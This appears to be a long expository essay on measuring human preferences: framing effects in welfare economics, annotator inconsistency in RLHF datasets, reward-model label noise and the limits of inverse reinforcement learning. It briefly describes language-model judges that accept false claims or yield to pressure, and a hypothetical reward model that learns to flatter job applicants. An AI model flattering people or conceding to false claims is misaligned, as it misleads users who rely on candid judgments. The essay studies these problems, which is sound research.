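Many economists accept that framing influences choices but still want to know what would be best for people by their own standards. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 to rely on the choices that people make in every frame. A frame is any feature of the situation that can affect a choice but doesn't change how good the options are, such as an anchor or the order of a list. In their approach, option x is unambiguously better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame.

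This relation can't form a cycle. Suppose x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. If a person had to choose from all three, x would rule out y, y would rule out z, and z would rule out x. She would have nothing left to choose, so the cycle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel therefore get an orderly ranking from inconsistent choices without guessing what is in anyone's mind.

The ranking usually has gaps. A student might be willing to pay up to $16 for the keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one. She is better off buying it for $10, because she would do so in both frames, and worse off buying it for $60. At $30 she would buy it only after seeing the high number, so the method gives no answer. It would also give no answer for someone whose choice between the disease programmes changed with the wording.

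Adding frames can only make the gaps larger, since a ranking that holds in ten frames may fail in the eleventh. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let researchers discard some choices when there is independent evidence that a person misunderstood the options. For example, few people would object to discarding the choice of an American in London who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right, since he did not want to be hit. It is much harder to decide whether someone who looks mainly at a bet's prize misunderstands the bet or simply values bets that way.

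### The inner rational agent

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected to this kind of correction in 2016. They think many behavioural economists treat a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts through errors of attention, memory and self-control. "Purifying" someone's preferences means removing these distortions to find out what the inner agent wants. Infante and his colleagues argue that psychology provides no evidence of such an agent and no explanation of how it would arrive at its preferences.

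Their main example is a man called Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is at the front. A version of Joe with the same feelings but perfect information, attention, self-control and reasoning may still want cake more when it is at the front. He has no false belief about cake, and no rule of logic requires a person to want it equally wherever it is placed. If he has made no error, there is nothing to correct and no hidden preference for fruit or cake to uncover.

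The objection is convincing for cases like Joe's, but less so for the two decisions about money, where people skipped a step of addition and everyone who saw the totals agreed. It also affects some proposals more than others. Bernheim has replied that his approach relies on people's own choices and does not need a hidden agent with complete preferences. This defends the ranking across frames well, but someone still has to decide which choices to discard as mistakes. Hausman argues that economists can correct people's preferences without believing in an inner agent, which fits his view that preferences are only evidence. He can ask whether the fruit would be better for Joe, but to answer he needs evidence about what is good for Joe other than Joe's choices.

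People's own reactions can help identify errors. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then let them reconsider any choices that broke those rules. Many wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic had tried something similar with eleven of the students who played for real money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so only after the experimenter showed them how they could lose money, and two refused to change anything.

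Such revisions suggest that people often regard inconsistency as a mistake. But they don't show that the students had a true preference before the conversation, because the students could have become consistent by changing either their choices or their prices, and the interviewer was pressing them to change something. Another student recognised that his answers were inconsistent but said he wouldn't change them. He explained that he had used "two different models" and thought both were good enough for betting.

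## What the choices and ratings used to train AI measure

The student who chose and priced bets by "two different models" had only a few dollars at stake, so his inconsistency mattered little. An annotator's answers help train a reward model, which can affect a chatbot's replies to millions of people. If annotators construct their preferences as the students did, what the reward model learns depends partly on how the company asked its questions. Several studies have looked for this effect in the data that researchers use to train and test AI systems.

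### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether annotators' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They sort answers into four kinds. In each example in the table, one annotator scored the same reply more than once on a scale with a maximum of 100.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example | What to do with it |
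|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a task that demands an answer | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" got 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment the annotator makes on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
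| Measurement artefact | Confusion or haste | A reply that only repeated the user's message got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may still be unsettled | A reply that agreed with a political statement about insurrection got 63 and 85 | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues expect training labels to be reliable when annotators understand the question in the same way, already hold a view, and use an interface that doesn't distort it. Many comparisons between a clearly better reply and a clearly worse one probably meet these conditions, but judgments about harm, political neutrality or emotional support meet them less often.

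### Repeated ratings in PRISM

The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people chatted with several language models and scored their replies. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of nearly identical prompts whose replies the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By this count, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent.

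That figure may overstate how often people changed their minds, because the software matched the prompts but not the replies. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the replies were identical too in only 65. The other 71 people or so may simply have liked one reply more than another. An appendix to the paper reports a much larger count at the same similarity threshold, where 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent. That rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are only loosely related or exactly the same. If it measured changes of mind, it should fall as the prompts become more alike, so it probably reflects differences between replies.

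The best evidence comes from 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they examined only inconsistent cases, their sample can't be used to estimate how often people give the same reply the same score.

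The classification also depends on the researchers' own judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and they treat this as support for their categories. But one of their criteria for a non-attitude was that no plausible preference could exist about such content, so the result follows largely from their definitions. The annotator who scored the greeting could have meant 100 as "nothing wrong with it" and 50 as "nothing special", although 10 is harder to explain. A person whose scores for a greeting vary widely might still choose it over an insult every time. Most reward models learn from comparisons of that kind, which don't require annotators to interpret a numerical scale.

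### Harm ratings in PluriHarms

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests, with 673 cases where the same person rated both requests in a pair. In 240 of these cases (36%), the two ratings were at least 15 points apart.

This count includes four pairs of requests that the researchers expected people to rate differently. In one pair, for example, the first request asked how a school records grades and the second asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. People rated the second 23 points more harmful on average, which looks like good judgment. The other three pairs are a fairer test because the researchers considered the two requests in each pair equivalent.

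| What both requests ask about | Average rating of each | Annotators more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| How to run a nuclear reactor past its safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

More than a fifth of annotators rated the two wordings of the app request substantially differently, but some went up and others down, so the averages hardly differ. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings would learn almost the same thing from either wording. The reactor requests are more worrying because the wording moved the average by 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to the version about "ignoring alarms" and 0 to the version about suppressing automatic shutdown. These differences are strong evidence of a wording effect if the two requests are equivalent, but they might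 not be. The first mentions rapidly increasing reactivity, while the second mentions maximising power output, which could sound more like reckless engineering than sabotage. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the researchers acknowledge that others might disagree.

They also ran their own survey, in which the average ratings of two versions of the same request differed by 18 points. But the survey had only 15 participants and two pairs of requests, and the difference was statistically significant for only one pair.

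### Do inconsistent annotators see less harm?

Random inconsistency would do limited damage, because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency in PluriHarms is biased. The more consistent half of the annotators rated the requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Across all annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

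For this analysis, the researchers measured inconsistency differently. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random groups of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings varied about as much within a theme as in random groups. Most annotators had ratios below 1, so their ratings were more consistent within themes than in random groups.

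However, requests on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. Suppose Ana rates every request about weapons 100 for harmfulness, while Ben gives 95 to a request for bomb-making instructions and 15 to a question about medieval swords. Ana's ratings don't vary within the theme, so she counts as perfectly consistent. Ben gets a worse ratio and a lower average, although he may be the more careful rater. If many annotators resemble Ana or Ben, strict raters will look more consistent than lenient ones, even if nobody changes their mind.

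The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators who decide by majority whether a request is harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. They report that removing the less consistent annotators changed the verdict on 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%. They also report in the abstract that filtering shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. But that is the difference between the two halves' averages, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

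The filtering can still do harm. If a company drops raters like Ben, its panels will call more requests harmful, and its chatbot may learn to refuse more of them. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered data, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

### Swapped choices

Wu adapted the experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they never made, to the comparison of AI replies. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies from a public dataset that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had collected for training. After each of ten choices, Wu showed them one reply on a new page, said they had selected it and asked why it was better. In four of the ten cases, it was the reply they had rejected.

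Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. One person had chosen an explanation that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Wu presents the result as a challenge to the assumption that annotators have stable preferences. But the software recorded each choice before it made the swap, so the swap could not have made the label wrong. A participant may have had a good reason to choose a reply and then failed to recognise that a similar text had replaced it, especially since the page no longer showed the two side by side. The explanations suggest that this often happened. In 69 of the 200 cases, what people wrote fitted the reply they had originally chosen, and in only 42 did it fit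 the substitute. Another 71 explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to fit either. (Language models did the sorting, and people checked it.)

The experiment is better evidence that annotators monitor their own choices poorly. About a fifth of the explanations after a swap described a reply that the person had turned down, which matters for methods that collect a reason with each comparison. Designers could reduce the risk by asking for the reason while both replies are still on the screen.

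A less prominent result in the paper raises more doubt about the labels. Wu's participants agreed with the original annotators of the same replies only 56% of the time, when chance would have produced 50%. People with firm but opposite views would also disagree, so this result doesn't show that anyone's preference was unstable.

Using language models as judges would not obviously help. Wu told fifteen of them, in a neutral tone, that they had picked the reply they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always objected, and the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu correctly stated their choice but said that the other reply was much better, the models usually agreed, at a median rate of 91% across the thirteen that Wu tested properly.

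### How much damage wrong labels do

To measure the effect of wrong labels, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from the same dataset after randomly reversing some of the labels. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a small model's scores for preferred and rejected replies. For a larger model, the gap halved when 33% were reversed. Reward models are usually tested on how often they rank new pairs as the annotators did, and this accuracy changed little. The small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

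Wu considers this dangerous because developers watch the accuracy and would not see the damage. A milder interpretation is that random errors shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order, as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels, so it isn't surprising that accuracy holds up. For example, if 80% of annotators prefer reply A, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of 1.39 points. If an error then reverses a random fifth of the labels, A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% and its lead to 0.75, but A is still ahead. The smaller gaps still matter, since a model trained on a limited number of labels may learn other patterns in place of preferences. In Wu's tests, longer replies tended to get higher scores even when the labels were clean, and a model trained on completely random labels still ranked replies partly by length.

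Errors that are not random can do more harm. Wu reversed all the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, where preferences are presumably weakest. This almost destroyed what the reward model learned, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. But the test exaggerates the effect of weak preferences. Annotators with no view about a pair would pick the recorded answer about half the time, so they would reverse around 15% of all labels rather than 30%. Something would have to push annotators the same way each time to reverse every label in the small-gap group, as an unusual wording of the question might.

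### Asking the same people again

One way to test whether labels are stable is to ask the same people twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They were more consistent when they had called one reply "much better" than when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers found the "slightly better" judgments so unreliable that they excluded them when testing their models. The sample is small, but the result fits Wu's expectation that close calls are less reliable. The basic Bradley–Terry method records only which reply won, so it gives a slight, unstable preference the same weight as a strong one.

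People can also judge consistently and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI replies were on a five-point scale. When a pair came back later in the opposite order, no one's rating moved by more than one point. But agreement between annotators was much weaker, from 0.33 for similarity of meaning to 0.61 for similarity of form, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. People may find similarity easier to judge than preference, but the result still shows why disagreement between annotators is poor evidence that each of them is guessing. Wu cites 2025 research by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators' preferences diverged on more than 30% of examples for systematic reasons rather than through random error.

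Pooled answers can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests where people will tolerate advertising in a chatbot's replies, repeatedly split its human comparisons into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each half. The two estimates agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.97 to 0.98 out of 1. This is good evidence that annotation isn't mostly noise. It doesn't rule out wording effects, because both halves came from the same question on the same screen, and any bias in the question would have affected both equally.

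### Ratings, rankings and screens

The type of question can matter as much for chatbot replies as it did for bets. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores that annotators gave to single replies with their rankings of the same replies in pairs, and sometimes the reply with the lower score won the comparison. In one such case, the annotators who ranked the replies chose the lower-scored one because it was dense with information and found the other dull. People who compared two replies also tended to write longer and more detailed explanations of how the replies differed. The paper attributes the conflicts to the way it asked for feedback. Some might also reflect ordinary disagreement between annotators, since it collected each score or ranking from three people and apparently used different people for the two tasks.

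Scoring replies and comparing them gave the same result when the replies were short and one was plainly wrong. The scores in those cases were also far apart. Comparisons don't record the size of that gap, so they treat a narrow win and an easy one alike. Scores do record it, but they depend on how people use the scale, a problem that comparisons avoid.

The interface people use to give feedback may also influence their answers. The 2025 book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because few people have studied how small changes affect users. One of its illustrations shows ChatGPT asking a user to choose between two replies with almost the same content.

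In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), participants compared sequences of actions in tasks where the researchers already knew the reward. Changing the interface or training participants in how to judge systematically altered the preferences they expressed, although the reward stayed the same. The paper concludes that human feedback reflects both people's preferences and the interface that collects them. It also treats this influence as useful, because a designer who knows which formula the reward model assumes can build an interface that leads people to answer as the formula predicts. That makes sense when the reward is known and people only need help seeing it. Questions about politics or grief have no known reward to check against, so a better fit to the formula might mean only that people have learned to answer as expected.

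### When the wording decides the reward

Unlike random error, the wording of a question can consistently shift annotators' choices toward one reply. Suppose a company asks annotators to compare a candid reply and a flattering reply to the man with the weak job application. When asked which reply gives better advice, 80% choose the candid one. When asked which they would rather receive, 30% do. The company combines the labels without recording which question each annotator saw.

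If p is the share of people who choose the candid reply, that reply's lead under the Bradley–Terry formula is log(p / (1 − p)). The table shows what the reward model learns from different mixtures of the two questions.

| Labels from the question about advice | Overall share for the candid reply | Learned lead of the candid reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
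| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |

With an even mix of labels, the candid reply leads by only 0.20. It leads by 0.85 when four fifths of the labels come from the question about advice, and the flattering reply leads when fewer than two fifths do. No annotator has changed their mind or made a mistake in any row. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would only make the company more certain of the number that mixture produces. An AI system trained on the result would flatter or criticise applicants depending on how many copies of each questionnaire the company had sent out.

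A company can keep the learned reward stable by using one wording of the question throughout, and many do. The reward still depends on that wording, and the company might not notice how much, because it would have no answers to a different wording for comparison.

### Judging against a standard

The company's first question asks annotators to judge quality, and its second asks what they want. Annotators can judge quality regardless of what they want, just as a dog show judge can award first prize to a poodle but prefer to own a spaniel. Critics of preferentism see most annotation as this kind of judging, because annotators will never use the replies themselves.

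The two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues studied seem to fall on different sides of this line. In the questions adapted from PRISM, they asked how much people liked an answer, which is close to asking for a preference. In the questions adapted from PluriHarms, they asked whether an accurate and helpful response "would be harmful in the real world", which is a question about consequences. Someone who rates the same dangerous request 100 in one wording and 0 in another has probably made at least one mistake about the world, and it would be odd to explain the difference by saying that she had no preference until someone asked.

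If labels are judgments, some of the psychological evidence is less of a problem, because a question can have a right answer even when people answer it unreliably. Teachers mark essays inconsistently, but few people conclude that no essay is better than another. It is better to train the markers and write a clearer mark scheme.

But annotators may interpret the same criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each could answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the problem. Their disagreement would look like a difference in preferences, and a company might build a personalised model for each group when it only needed to explain the question. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, or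 checking whether particular questions work differently for different groups.

### Three roles for annotators

Someone also has to decide whose standard annotators should apply. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators could play.

- Extension: annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to decide. If the designers disagree with a label, they have no reason not to change it.
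- Evidence: annotators help the designers to find something out. This may be a fact, such as whether a reply is true, or what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive.
- Authority: annotators decide on behalf of the public, somewhat as a jury or a small legislature does. Their decision gives the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, even if the designers think it mistaken.

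These roles call for different people, questions and checks.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which reply best fits company policy? | As error, which designers can find by comparing labels with their own |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | As error, which a majority vote may correct |
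| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | As information, so designers should keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | As something to settle fairly, perhaps by majority vote |

Coyne finds all three roles in published work, often unexplained and sometimes mixed together. OpenAI's work on GPT-3 mostly fits extension, since the researchers preferred to recruit annotators whose labels matched their own. Researchers at Anthropic mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne classes as evidence. But they also discussed hard cases with the annotators in an online chat, which made the annotators' judgments less independent.

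Evidence and authority can support each other. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries are often right and partly because ordinary citizens sit on them. Extension and authority can't support each other, because annotators picked for agreeing with a company do not represent the public. Coyne warns that a company could mix extension and authority to avoid responsibility, by presenting its own choices as the independent verdict of others.

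Vague instructions can mix the roles by accident. OpenAI asked its annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could reasonably wonder whether to apply company policy, her own view or the standards of her community. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators often agree so little. If so, some of the instability that seems to show that annotators lack preferences comes instead from incomplete instructions.

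The role also determines whether a company may drop inconsistent annotators. Under extension, it can drop anyone who doesn't reproduce its judgments. If it wants evidence about facts, it can drop people who contradict themselves, provided that its test detects actual contradictions and doesn't penalise annotators like Ben. Under authority, dropping them is much harder to justify, because voters don't lose their vote for changing their minds. In PluriHarms, the filter would mostly remove people who see less harm, so applying it would change the outcome by changing who gets a vote.

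### Noise models, inattention and clear-cut cases

Defenders of current methods can reply that statisticians already know how to handle unreliable answers, for example by adding a term to the reward model for each annotator's reliability or each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but doubt that they are enough, because an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording. In the job application example, if the company had recorded which question each annotator saw, a model with a term for wording would recover both leads, 1.39 and −0.85, and the mixture would no longer matter. But the company would still have to choose whether to train on advice that people judge to be good or on replies that they would like to get. A richer model also needs data in which the wording varies and the same people answer more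 than once, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that most datasets lack repeated answers.

Annotators may be inconsistent simply because they are bored. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks, and that they depend on the type of content and the wording. This makes pure carelessness unlikely, but it doesn't exclude lapses of attention on particular items. In PRISM, 18 of the 44 clearest cases were greetings, thanks and other routine exchanges, where a bored person would move the slider without thinking. These items should be treated much the same under either explanation, because a score given to "Hi there!" without a preference or without looking is not evidence about human values.

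The strongest defence of this data is that many comparisons are easy. Judgments of "much better" are more stable than judgments of "slightly better", ratings and rankings agree about short factual answers, and 89% of annotators gave the two Goldman Sachs questions ratings within 15 points of each other. A reward model can learn a lot from such cases, including that a reply should answer the question, get facts right and not repeat the user's message. Where two replies are almost equally good, a wrong label usually does little harm.

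This defence applies less often as AI systems improve, because a model that rarely makes obvious mistakes produces fewer easy comparisons. It also fails for questions that are both hard and important. For example, some annotators find it hard to decide whether an AI should answer a request about reactor controls, and either wrongly answering or wrongly refusing could do harm.

Checking for instability is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend letting annotators say they are unsure, and asking about accuracy and completeness separately instead of asking for an overall verdict. Coyne likewise proposes splitting annotation into parts, each with the role that suits it. A company could then ask experts whether a medical reply is true and a representative sample of the public whether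 a joke is acceptable. It would still have to decide how much a reply's truth should count against its tone, because no annotator would have judged that.

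## Whether values can be inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do, so its results don't depend on the wording of a question. But people's actions depend on how they make decisions as well as on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone, even by favouring simple explanations.

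### One action, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function fit a person if together they produce what that person does in every situation.

Suppose that whenever Sam is in a pub at ten in the evening and can either order another beer or go home, he orders the beer. At least four pairs of preferences and decision-making processes fit this behaviour.

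| Explanation | Reward for the beer and for going home | How Sam chooses | What an AI that served his goal would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 and 0 | Takes the higher reward | Order the beer |
| Anti-rational | −1 and 0 | Takes the lower reward | Get him home |
| No goal | 0 and 0 | Orders beer whatever the rewards are | Nothing in particular |
| Tempted | 1 and 2 | Triples any reward that comes at once, so the beer counts as 3 and a clear head tomorrow as 2 | Help him leave |

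All four Sams order the same beer, so behaviour alone cannot rule out the anti-rational Sam or the Sam with no goal, though most people would dismiss both. Watching him for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation. Asking him would not help either, because speech is also behaviour. The anti-rational Sam would say that he wants the beer because saying so gets him what he doesn't want.

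Researchers already knew that several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, but they can reduce that ambiguity by watching a person in different environments. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough, a learned reward will carry over to new ones even when the data don't fully identify it. That helps only if the researcher knows the person's planner, meaning how the person turns rewards into actions. If the planner is unknown, any reward function fits Sam's behaviour, because some planner would turn it into the same actions. A wrong guess could be serious, because whatever an AI does, under some reward function its choice is at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

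### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often deal with ambiguity by choosing the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the person, whatever it is.
2. Applying its planner to its reward gives the person's behaviour, so a program for the behaviour needs to be only slightly longer than the program for the pair.
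3. A few more lines turn the behaviour into a new pair. One version gives a reward of 1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest reward.

The new pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest possible pair, but it gives no useful information about what the person wants. The same steps produce the anti-rational pair and the pair with no goal.

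Simplicity also can't distinguish any explanation from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse them back before choosing, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. So the idea that Sam wants a clear head but gives in to temptation is hardly simpler than the idea that he wants to avoid a clear head and makes the opposite mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation of a real person's behaviour is more complex than the useless ones. It has to include the strength of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects offers for chocolate than for wine. It also depends on judgments about what is rational, which vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person over time.

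The argument requires a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible explanation, but they would have to know that explanation first. Accounting for a program's running time doesn't solve the problem either. Requiring the reward and the planner to be about equally complex also fails, because an observer could then treat Sam as rational on some days and as having no goal on others.

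### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These can't come from observation alone. A few would go a long way with Sam:

- People have goals. This rules out the Sam with no goal.
- People are better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the anti-rational Sam.
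- What people plan when they are calm shows what they want better than what they do when tempted. If Sam had planned to leave at ten, this favours the tempted Sam over the rational one.

Few would dispute the assumptions that people have goals and some ability to reach them. The assumption about calm plans is more controversial, because it gives Sam's plans in the afternoon more weight than Sam's choices in the pub.

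The proof applies to human observers too, yet people judge one another's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions of this kind. Russell could accept that, since he already thinks a machine needs a model of how people think. But the machine can't get that model from behaviour alone, so someone has to build in at least part of it.

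Information about how a person reaches a decision could also help. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand would beat it, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice may stay in because she wants the money and thinks the odds favour her, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and thinks his confidence means he has the better hand. Opposite goals would lead her to the same action. If we could read her thoughts as a computer program and saw that it calculated the odds from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first need to know which part of the program represented the cards, and labelling the parts of a human brain is much harder than reading the variable names in a program.

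### How much a wrong model of people matters

In practice, researchers choose a planner, usually the Boltzmann rule, and hope it is close enough to how people behave. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how close it has to be. To set ambiguity aside, they assume the data would identify the right reward if the model of the person were correct.

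Hong and colleagues first show that in tasks where actions vary continuously, such as steering, they can always construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one. This person has to be strangely biased towards the actions in the data, so they doubt that such cases arise often. They then prove that under a further condition, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. The condition is roughly that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will never switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Many common biases seem to satisfy it, although they found a simple navigation task where it fails.

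They also collected data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong position for the pad. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers made its model of the players more realistic. This is encouraging, but the algorithm had to infer only one number, the pad's position.

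Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, which is by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, because two functions with tiny numbers can be close together and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders. They instead compare how reward functions rank courses of action. They prove that, by this measure, the Boltzmann rule and similar models can't guarantee a roughly correct reward if the observed behaviour differs even slightly from what the model predicts.

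The same is true of arbitrarily small errors about how much people discount the future or what they expect their actions to do. In a simplified case, Ann can gain 900 points today but lose 1,000 tomorrow, and she values tomorrow's points at 91% of today's. The offer is worth 900 − 910 = −10 to her, so she refuses. An algorithm that assumes 89% calculates 900 − 890 = 10, so it has to explain her refusal by a dislike she doesn't have, worth more than 10 points. If both amounts were a hundred times larger, the same error about her discounting would lead it to infer a dislike worth more than 1,000 points.

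A wrong value of β in the Boltzmann rule stretches or shrinks all the inferred rewards by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

These results are compatible. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, and note that a narrower set might avoid some of the problems. Hong and colleagues study cases with few unknowns and well-behaved biases. An algorithm is much more likely to infer correctly where a pilot wants to land than what a person values in life.

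A good fit to the data doesn't show that the model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the maximum-entropy model, a close relative of the Boltzmann rule, can explain any pattern of behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. The method will therefore return a reward even if people choose in a completely different way than the model assumes, and that reward may not be theirs. This does little harm for some purposes. For example, a map service can recommend good routes if it predicts which ones drivers will choose, even if its model of their reasons is wrong.

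### When a bias makes inference easier

People's mistakes can reveal what they want. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and random error. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds made the reward function easier to infer than perfect rationality did, provided the algorithm knew the kind and strength of the irrationality.

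Random error is the easiest case to understand. If Ben always picks the film he likes more, his choices show only his ranking. If he sometimes picks the other one by mistake, how often he does so also shows how strong his preference is. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a film he picks 95% of the time is about 2.9 points above its alternative, and one he picks 55% of the time is about 0.2 points above its alternative.

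Chan and colleagues found a similar effect with simulated drivers who differed in how much they cared about speed. The far-sighted drivers all merged between two cars. The short-sighted ones did too, except those who cared a lot about speed, who left the road to overtake. There were four candidate reward functions, so guessing would give the true one a probability of 25%. The algorithm still gave it about 25% after watching a far-sighted driver, but about 50% after watching one of the most short-sighted (a geometric average, calculated from the paper's scores).

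If the algorithm treated biased people as rational apart from random noise, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead may walk to a small reward nearby without noticing a large one further away. The algorithm would infer that the two rewards were worth about the same to her. Knowing the type of bias was often enough, even without its exact strength, so a rough model of human error can be much better than none. But all of this evidence comes from simulated people with one known bias each, whereas real people have many at once.

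### Missing options and people who are still learning

An observer can also be wrong about what a person was able to do. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because she has no real chance to assess a cheaper one. A robot that treats her purchase as a choice between the two will wrongly infer that she values the packaging. In the worst case, her choice serves her true goals worse than every other option the robot counts as available to her, and the robot learns nearly the opposite of what she wants.

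*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, describes the same problem in interpreting why people stay at home. They may enjoy being there, have children to look after, or lack usable transport. If a city planned its buses on the assumption that these people prefer to stay in, it could leave them stuck at home.

People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) considers a film service whose user is still exploring genres. If we assume only that her choices become nearly as good on average as always picking her favourite, the service can learn which genre that is just by treating her latest choice as her favourite. But no method is guaranteed to find out how much better the favourite is or how the other genres compare. If she ends up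 watching only thrillers, for example, her choices may never show whether she prefers comedies to documentaries.

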